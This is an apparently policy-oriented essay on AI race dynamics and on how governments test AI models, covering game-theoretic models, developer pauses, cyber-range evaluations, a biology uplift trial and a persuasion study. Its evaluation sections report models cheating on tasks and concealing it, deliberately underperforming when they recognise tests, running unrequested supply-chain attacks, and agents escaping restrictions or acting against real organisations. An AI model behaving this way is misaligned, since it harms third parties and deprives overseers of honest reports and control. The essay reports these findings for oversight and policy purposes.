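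Evidence only has this effect if it moves a government's estimates past the point where rushing stops being the better choice. A government that learns D is 150, having assumed 100, will still rush. Good evidence might also show that the risk really is 1 point, in which case even a loss of 900 from a disaster would not stop a self-interested state from rushing. Third countries could find that unbearable, because they would suffer the disaster too and neither player counts their losses.

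Mengesha cites experiments in which people played a game modelled on climate change, where the group had to contribute enough money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments may behave differently from players in a laboratory, but they face the same uncertainty with AI, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

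Some models make a race inevitable by leaving out the possibility of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone can only lose under this formula, which includes no benefit from pausing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The conclusions of both papers depend mostly on what their models include.

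### When each side would hold back if the other did

Competition can be modeled as a *stag hunt* as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but does not want to keep waiting for it if the other has left.

Changing one number turns the two-state example into a stag hunt. Suppose that D is 100 and that a state still loses 10 by falling behind, but gains only 4 by getting ahead. If its rival tests, a state now gets 0 by testing and −1 by rushing, so it prefers to test. If its rival rushes, it gets −15 by testing and −10 by rushing, so it rushes too. Both "everyone tests" and "everyone rushes" are therefore stable, and a state should test only if it is more than 83% confident that its rival will. Reassuring each government that the other will test can be enough to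 make both test, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a government rushes even when it is certain that its rival will test.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust problem of this kind. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous, because a rival facing permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it. This is a good reply to someone who holds both assumptions, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the risks are modest and the advantage is large but not decisive.

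In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad a disaster would have to be to change the game that two states are playing. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, with ruinous results for both. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control is worth −C to each state.

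For two equally capable states in a fairly predictable race, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If luck matters twice as much, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up improves a state's chances less. They also fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits. Someone who thinks loss of control could mean human extinction will find all these thresholds low.

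An unequal race can be worse. Suppose the leader would normally win 88% of the time and C is 2. The leader pauses, because it expects to win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard then races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, which is the one opponents of a pause fear, "subversion".

These results depend on the generous assumptions that a pause removes all of the risk and that each state chooses only once. The 15% comes loosely from surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The paper also argues that a pause is becoming more likely because open letters, polls and new government institutes show that fear of AI is growing. This is its weakest part, because governments that founded safety institutes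 have gone on supporting their own AI industries, so they evidently do not yet think that C is high enough to justify stopping.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most of this work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

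A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The model also includes how much capability varies between teams. When it varies widely, a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

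The model gives the following chances of disaster. The first three rows use a capability range of 2, and the last row uses a range of 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, narrower range | 0% | 56% | 42% |

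These results are useful for comparison but not as forecasts, because the scales are arbitrary. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, the risk rises as the teams learn more (first row).

This is because different teams take risks in each case. If teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams may learn that they are nearly level, and then both take risks. The leader's safety level in that case is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

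In the last row, however, learning about rivals lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined when such learning raises the risk and when it lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck, and call a race more *decisive* the more reliably a small lead brings victory.

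They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in very decisive races. In their main example, with two hostile states, public information becomes more dangerous when a state with a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, wins more than about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, cutting corners on safety does little to help even a close rival, and states that learn they are far apart compete less. Races in which states knew no one's capability, including their own, were never riskier than races in which each state knew only its own.

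The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss illustrate their model but do not test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. In the case of Sputnik, public information instead sped up the race, because the launch showed a close rival that it had to hurry. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy and how close the rivals were, and a failed satellite launch carried no risk of global catastrophe.

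It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and its developers are confident of fast progress, and both conditions seem to apply to frontier AI. But AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another within months, so small leads have decided little so far.

A government should also be careful about what kind of information it shares. The warning from these models is about sharing information on who is ahead. Evidence about the technology's danger has different effects, as the two-state game showed, and so does evidence that a rival is keeping a promise.

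### Races that continue over time

In the models above, each side chooses once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays level with safety research, but once that firm pulls ahead of it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

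If the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. If it is high, pacing (advancing only as fast as safety research) is stable and racing is not. In between, both patterns are stable, and both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. With the growth rates in Fudenberg and Koh's example, and a constant risk above the safety level, pacing becomes possible when the disaster rate reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and racing stops being stable above 1. These thresholds assume that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm gives up less by waiting for it.

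The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they would race at a risk that is "low" for them but could be far higher than the public would accept. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the neglect of harm to others, and the contest itself. A pact between developers would mostly remove the contest, but a government would still have to deal with the harm to everyone else.

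Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. Companies often use a model internally before they release it. If rivals see only the released model, a company that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten it. Openness can therefore help sustain an existing agreement, even though it can provoke a race between rivals that have none. I don't think the two results contradict each other, since Armstrong and colleagues use a one-shot model, in which nobody has a chance to retaliate.

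*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation between developers easier, each corresponding to part of the two-state game. Cooperation is easier when the parties trust one another to cooperate, gain more when everybody does (0 / 0), lose less if they are let down (−15), gain less from letting others down (5), and see mutual rushing as worse (−10). Several of these can change without a treaty. For instance, joint safety research raises the value of cooperating, and a customer that refuses to buy untested models lowers the reward for rushing.

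*The IAEA Solution* describes another way to change the payoffs, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact can be self-enforcing, since the country that is behind loses access to the discoveries if it cheats. This could appeal to countries that have little hope of leading in AI.

### What developers have done

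Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports part of this theory. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This is close to how the leading developer behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where its safety depends on the size of its lead. Mengesha notes a similar provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

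Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without waiting for an agreement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

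This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that one would do so for long. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own agents had broken into outside systems or escaped their restrictions, so the companies had new reasons to fear lawsuits, regulation and further accidents. In terms of the two-state game, they had learned that rushing was more harmful to them than they had thought. The August pauses also came at about the same time, which limited how much either company could lose to the other. No leading developer is yet known to have stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

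People in the industry have asked for help with this problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and then global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

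People in a stag hunt, who would hold back if they knew that others would, would make such appeals. But so would a company that wants to look responsible or to slow its competitors, so the appeals alone are weak evidence. Letting in an evaluator who might report bad news is better evidence, because the company takes a risk by doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. One large developer outside a pact may be enough to make the others reconsider.

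### The case against coordination

The most serious argument for racing is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). With a lead of two years rather than two weeks, a country can use some of that time for testing and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports his argument, because in its model the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. A badly designed agreement could even do harm by bringing rivals level, when they are most tempted to cut corners.

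There are two good replies to the argument for a lead. First, the leader has to use its lead to improve safety, and a government that has justified its AI programme by the need to stay ahead will find it difficult to stop and wait. Second, the laggard responds to the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the danger between moderate rivals but increases it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by the same group, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. So the argument for a lead is strongest against a weak or fairly friendly rival, a description that does not fit the United States and China very well. Each can also convince itself that the world would be safer if it were ahead.

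A second objection is that restraint rewards whoever cheats. The −15 in the two-state game represents this problem, which is also why Roussel and colleagues' subversion case matters. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be right about stopping alone, but advocates of coordination mostly propose that each side hold back only while the other does. Cheating then helps only if it stays hidden long enough to produce a useful lead, so the strength of the objection depends on how quickly cheating can be detected. Governments can also begin with small steps, such as sharing test methods, where being cheated does little harm.

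Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and concludes that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. He cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But that example shows how countries behave when they are already at war, when nobody expects arms control to work. His comparison identifies real difficulties, such as the overlap between AI's civilian and military uses, but the paper is preliminary and its numerical index should not carry much weight.

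The objection that worries me most is that an international body able to stop AI training anywhere would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. It would need to inspect data centres, punish violators and decide who may build the most capable systems. Even a modest agreement could protect the companies that are already ahead, as critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz have warned. An agreement between competitors to slow down can look very much like a cartel.

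Advocates can answer that a race concentrates power too. If the winner takes everything, one government or company ends up with more power than any inspectorate would have, and Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of racing. An agreement also does not need a world regulator, because two countries can inspect each other under narrow rules that expire unless both renew them. But this answer works best for limited agreements. A permanent worldwide ban would need much stronger enforcement, and the people who propose one still need to explain who would supervise the enforcers.

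## Tests of AI models and trials with people

To find out how dangerous an AI system is, a government can have experts test the model, or it can give the model to people and measure what they manage to do with it. Tests of the model alone are faster and much more common. Trials with people are slow and expensive, but they come closer to showing whether somebody could do harm with the model, which is usually what a government wants to know.

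### From a score to a policy

A minister who hears that a new model "can hack companies" usually doesn't hear how testers reached that conclusion. They gave the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, under particular conditions, such as how long it had and whether anyone was defending the network. The test produced a score, perhaps three successes in ten attempts, and someone inferred from it how much danger real companies are in.

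*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Some claims are about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, and others are about abstract qualities, such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that people can use a model as a calculator, but poor evidence that the model is intelligent.

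The main example Salaudeen and colleagues use is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. On a harder subset called GPQA Diamond, the best models now get around 95%, up from 36% in 2023, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Scores like these support the claim that models can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. They are weaker evidence about specialised science in general, because the test omits fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the scores do very little to support the claim, made by some developers, that models can reason like graduate students. The UN panel also treats the test as a measure of reasoning, introducing GPQA Diamond as a "PhD-level scientific reasoning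 test".

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest judging whether a test supports a claim by checking whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with established measures, captures the intended quality and gives results that hold in other settings. They would also check what happens when people act on the results. For tests of dangerous abilities, the hardest check is usually whether the results hold outside the laboratory.

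Under one proposed rule, developers would state, before anyone uses an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims their tests support and why. The rule would take little effort to follow and would expose many vague claims. It also matters for regulation, because benchmark results already help determine how models are classified by risk under the European Union's AI Act. A poor test could make a dangerous model look safe, or lead a government to restrict a harmless one.

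### A simulated attack on a company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An AI model being tested starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole system. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a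 second network that includes industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run could easily succeed once in ten attempts, or five times. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% interval, which leaves out success rates that would make the observed result very surprising. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and if it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. For 6 in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

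These intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck would produce a gap of three or more successes in about one comparison in four. Ten attempts are therefore too few to show whether the newer version is better at this task, although its success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it is. AISI would need around 100 attempts to measure a success rate to within about ten percentage points.

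A single success in ten attempts can show that a model is able to do a task, provided that it did not cheat. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%.

A government may not need a precise success rate, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. At 30%, the chance is 97%. This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, though someone might on a real network.

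AISI's practice networks have no active defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. AISI does not know whether the model could attack a well-defended network. A thousand more attempts on the same practice network would not answer that question, because the intervals around the results reflect only chance variation between attempts, not how far the practice network differs from a real one.

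Based on this evidence, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. This advice seems proportionate, since the precautions are cheap and would be worth taking even if the test overstated the danger. The test's ten attempts would be a much weaker basis for banning the model.

Some sceptics think people have made too much of these results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its release. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and defenders may have used that time well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important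 software.

In mid-2026, AISI found that recent *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a government that sees a dangerous cyber ability appear in a closed model has roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

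In September, AISI tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tends to do, rather than what it can do. In simulations, the model carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so these figures do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

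### When tests become too easy

The UN panel lists several weaknesses of current AI testing. One is that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. These tests, which researchers call *saturated*, can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

Saturation has already affected the most widely quoted measure of how well AI agents work alone. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes time horizons for software tasks at a success rate of 50%. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.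 Measuring a time horizon requires tasks long enough that the model often fails, and METR no longer had enough of them.

AISI has the same problem with its own set of cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and solved the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

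That limit was 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write, for each task. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens on its practice networks, and they were still improving when they reached 100 million. AISI knows that the lower limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

AISI's estimate of how fast the cyber time horizon is growing has also changed quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the newer figure does not depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

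The shortage of hard test tasks is a serious problem for if-then commitments. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours. With METR's tasks as they stood in May 2026, nobody could have measured whether a model had passed that threshold. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, and timing them means paying experts to spend days on each one. AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the others. A legislature that sets a threshold should therefore also fund the tests needed to measure it.

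### Other ways to get a misleading score

If a test's questions and answers appeared in a model's training data, the model can score well from memory without being able to answer similar questions. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions were any good.

A model can also get a high score by cheating. For example, it might find the file that contains the answer instead of breaking into the system as the task required. AISI found that every model it checked for this behaviour tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it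 cheated.

The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. A government should therefore want to know how a model got its score, since a count of successes may include some achieved through shortcuts.

Other problems make a model look safer than it is. The UN panel includes deception, in which a system systematically misleads people about its knowledge, plans or abilities. Evaluation awareness makes this worse because a model that recognizes a test for dangerous abilities can do badly on purpose, whether or not anyone instructed it to. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

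Test environments are hard to disguise. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluation awareness makes a model's failures in tests harder to interpret than its successes. If a model takes over a practice network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or may be holding back. Similarly, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. This is awkward for developers, who want tests to show that a model is safe, because tests are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out.

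Researchers have few good methods for testing how an AI agent affects its surroundings, and agents working together may collude or interfere with each other. Testing agents can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes ways to address these weaknesses. Evaluators can build more realistic and changing test environments, though these cost more than a question-and-answer test and few organisations have paid for them. They can also examine the model's internal activity, for example by training a second program to detect signs of dishonesty in it. Outside evaluators can do that with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual. This makes the developer's control over access a bigger problem, because it determines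 which methods outsiders can use as well as which results they see.

The last response is to keep measuring after release, when people are using the model for real tasks. Developers can share usage patterns with personal details removed, but there is no common standard for doing this. Sharing usage patterns also does not work for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer cannot see how people use them.

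### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Many governments worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. But someone who reads a good procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

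In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

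The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants knew the goals but received no instructions for reaching them, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

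This result does not prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

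The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of people grew the cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far.

After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering a beginner's chances of success and with it more than doubling them. Because they did not plan this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than a planned result.

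Their records also suggest why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle living cells by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

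The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That is a reason to examine the methods closely, but they are sound. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and they registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

### What a null result on old models can settle

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the trial had been over for six months and developers had released newer models. This delay matters more for a null result than for a positive one. If a model helps beginners in the laboratory, a later model will probably help them at least as much, unless its developer adds safeguards. But a later model might also help where an earlier one failed, because developers may have fixed what went wrong.

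That could easily happen here. Hong and colleagues point out that biology tools released since the trial make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though a photo of cells that are growing poorly is an obvious thing to ask about.

The conditions also limit what the result can show. The participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But a real attacker might have more time, better software or help from other people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

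Still, the trial should lower a government's estimate of what mid-2025 chatbots could do for an unaided beginner. It also gives some reason to think that a lack of practical skill is a barrier that a model better at answering questions will not necessarily remove. But it does not settle whether late-2026 models would help, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

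Governments could fund repeated trials with the same tasks to compare each new generation of models with the last. These trials should record how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, because counting only complete successes discards most of the information when very few people finish. But an eight-week trial will always lag behind the newest model, so a government that waits for a trial before every decision will be relying on results from old models.

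### AI against expert persuaders

A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found a clear effect. It included four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

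The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. The human persuaders shifted them less, even though many had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
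| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics themselves. They were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

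The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were which.

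This result suggests that limiting the length or speed of an AI's messages in political conversations could be a safeguard. But the experiment did not test such a limit in the real world, and it would make the AI less useful to someone who wants detailed information. The limit would also not affect propagandists who run their own models.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, gave 7 pence more than the comparison group. However, a decision about £1 may not predict how people behave when more is at stake.

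Most of the effect on people's opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

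This is good evidence that current AI models can persuade people better than skilled strangers can in a text chat. It is weaker evidence that AI will decide elections. The participants were paid to take part in a long conversation that most voters would not sit through. An effect of 1.9 points also matters much more if a campaign can reach millions of people rather than a few thousand. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

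A government also has to extrapolate further from the biology trial than from the persuasion trial. Much political persuasion already happens in text, so the persuasion experiments come fairly close to the situation that worries people. A biological attack involves many steps that can't happen in a chatbot conversation, and an ethical experiment has to leave out the most dangerous ones.

### Joint testing across borders

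Few countries can run tests like these alone. In November 2024, governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop shared methods. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator.

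The members have carried out joint tests, including an exercise on AI agents published in July 2025 and described in the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its main aim was to find better ways to test agents, so the results are not a ranking of models.

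An earlier exercise led by Singapore shows why countries need to compare results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the network's members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the scoring also varied when an AI model judged the answers instead of a person. So if a model seems less safe in Telugu than in English, the cause may be the model or the automated judge, and someone who reads Telugu has to check.

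The UN panel similarly found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also fail to recognise local forms of crime, such as a mobile-money scam written in an East African language. Governments in the region learn little about this risk from an English-language test in London. Kenya is the network's only African member, so most of these gaps will remain unless more countries join or other institutes do the testing for them.

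Testing methods matter as much as language. AISI has shown that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Suppose one institute lets a model use 10 million tokens on a practice network and another allows 100 million. Even if both worked carefully, they could reach different conclusions about whether the same model had crossed a dangerous threshold. If their governments had agreed to act at that threshold, arguments about the test would delay their response.

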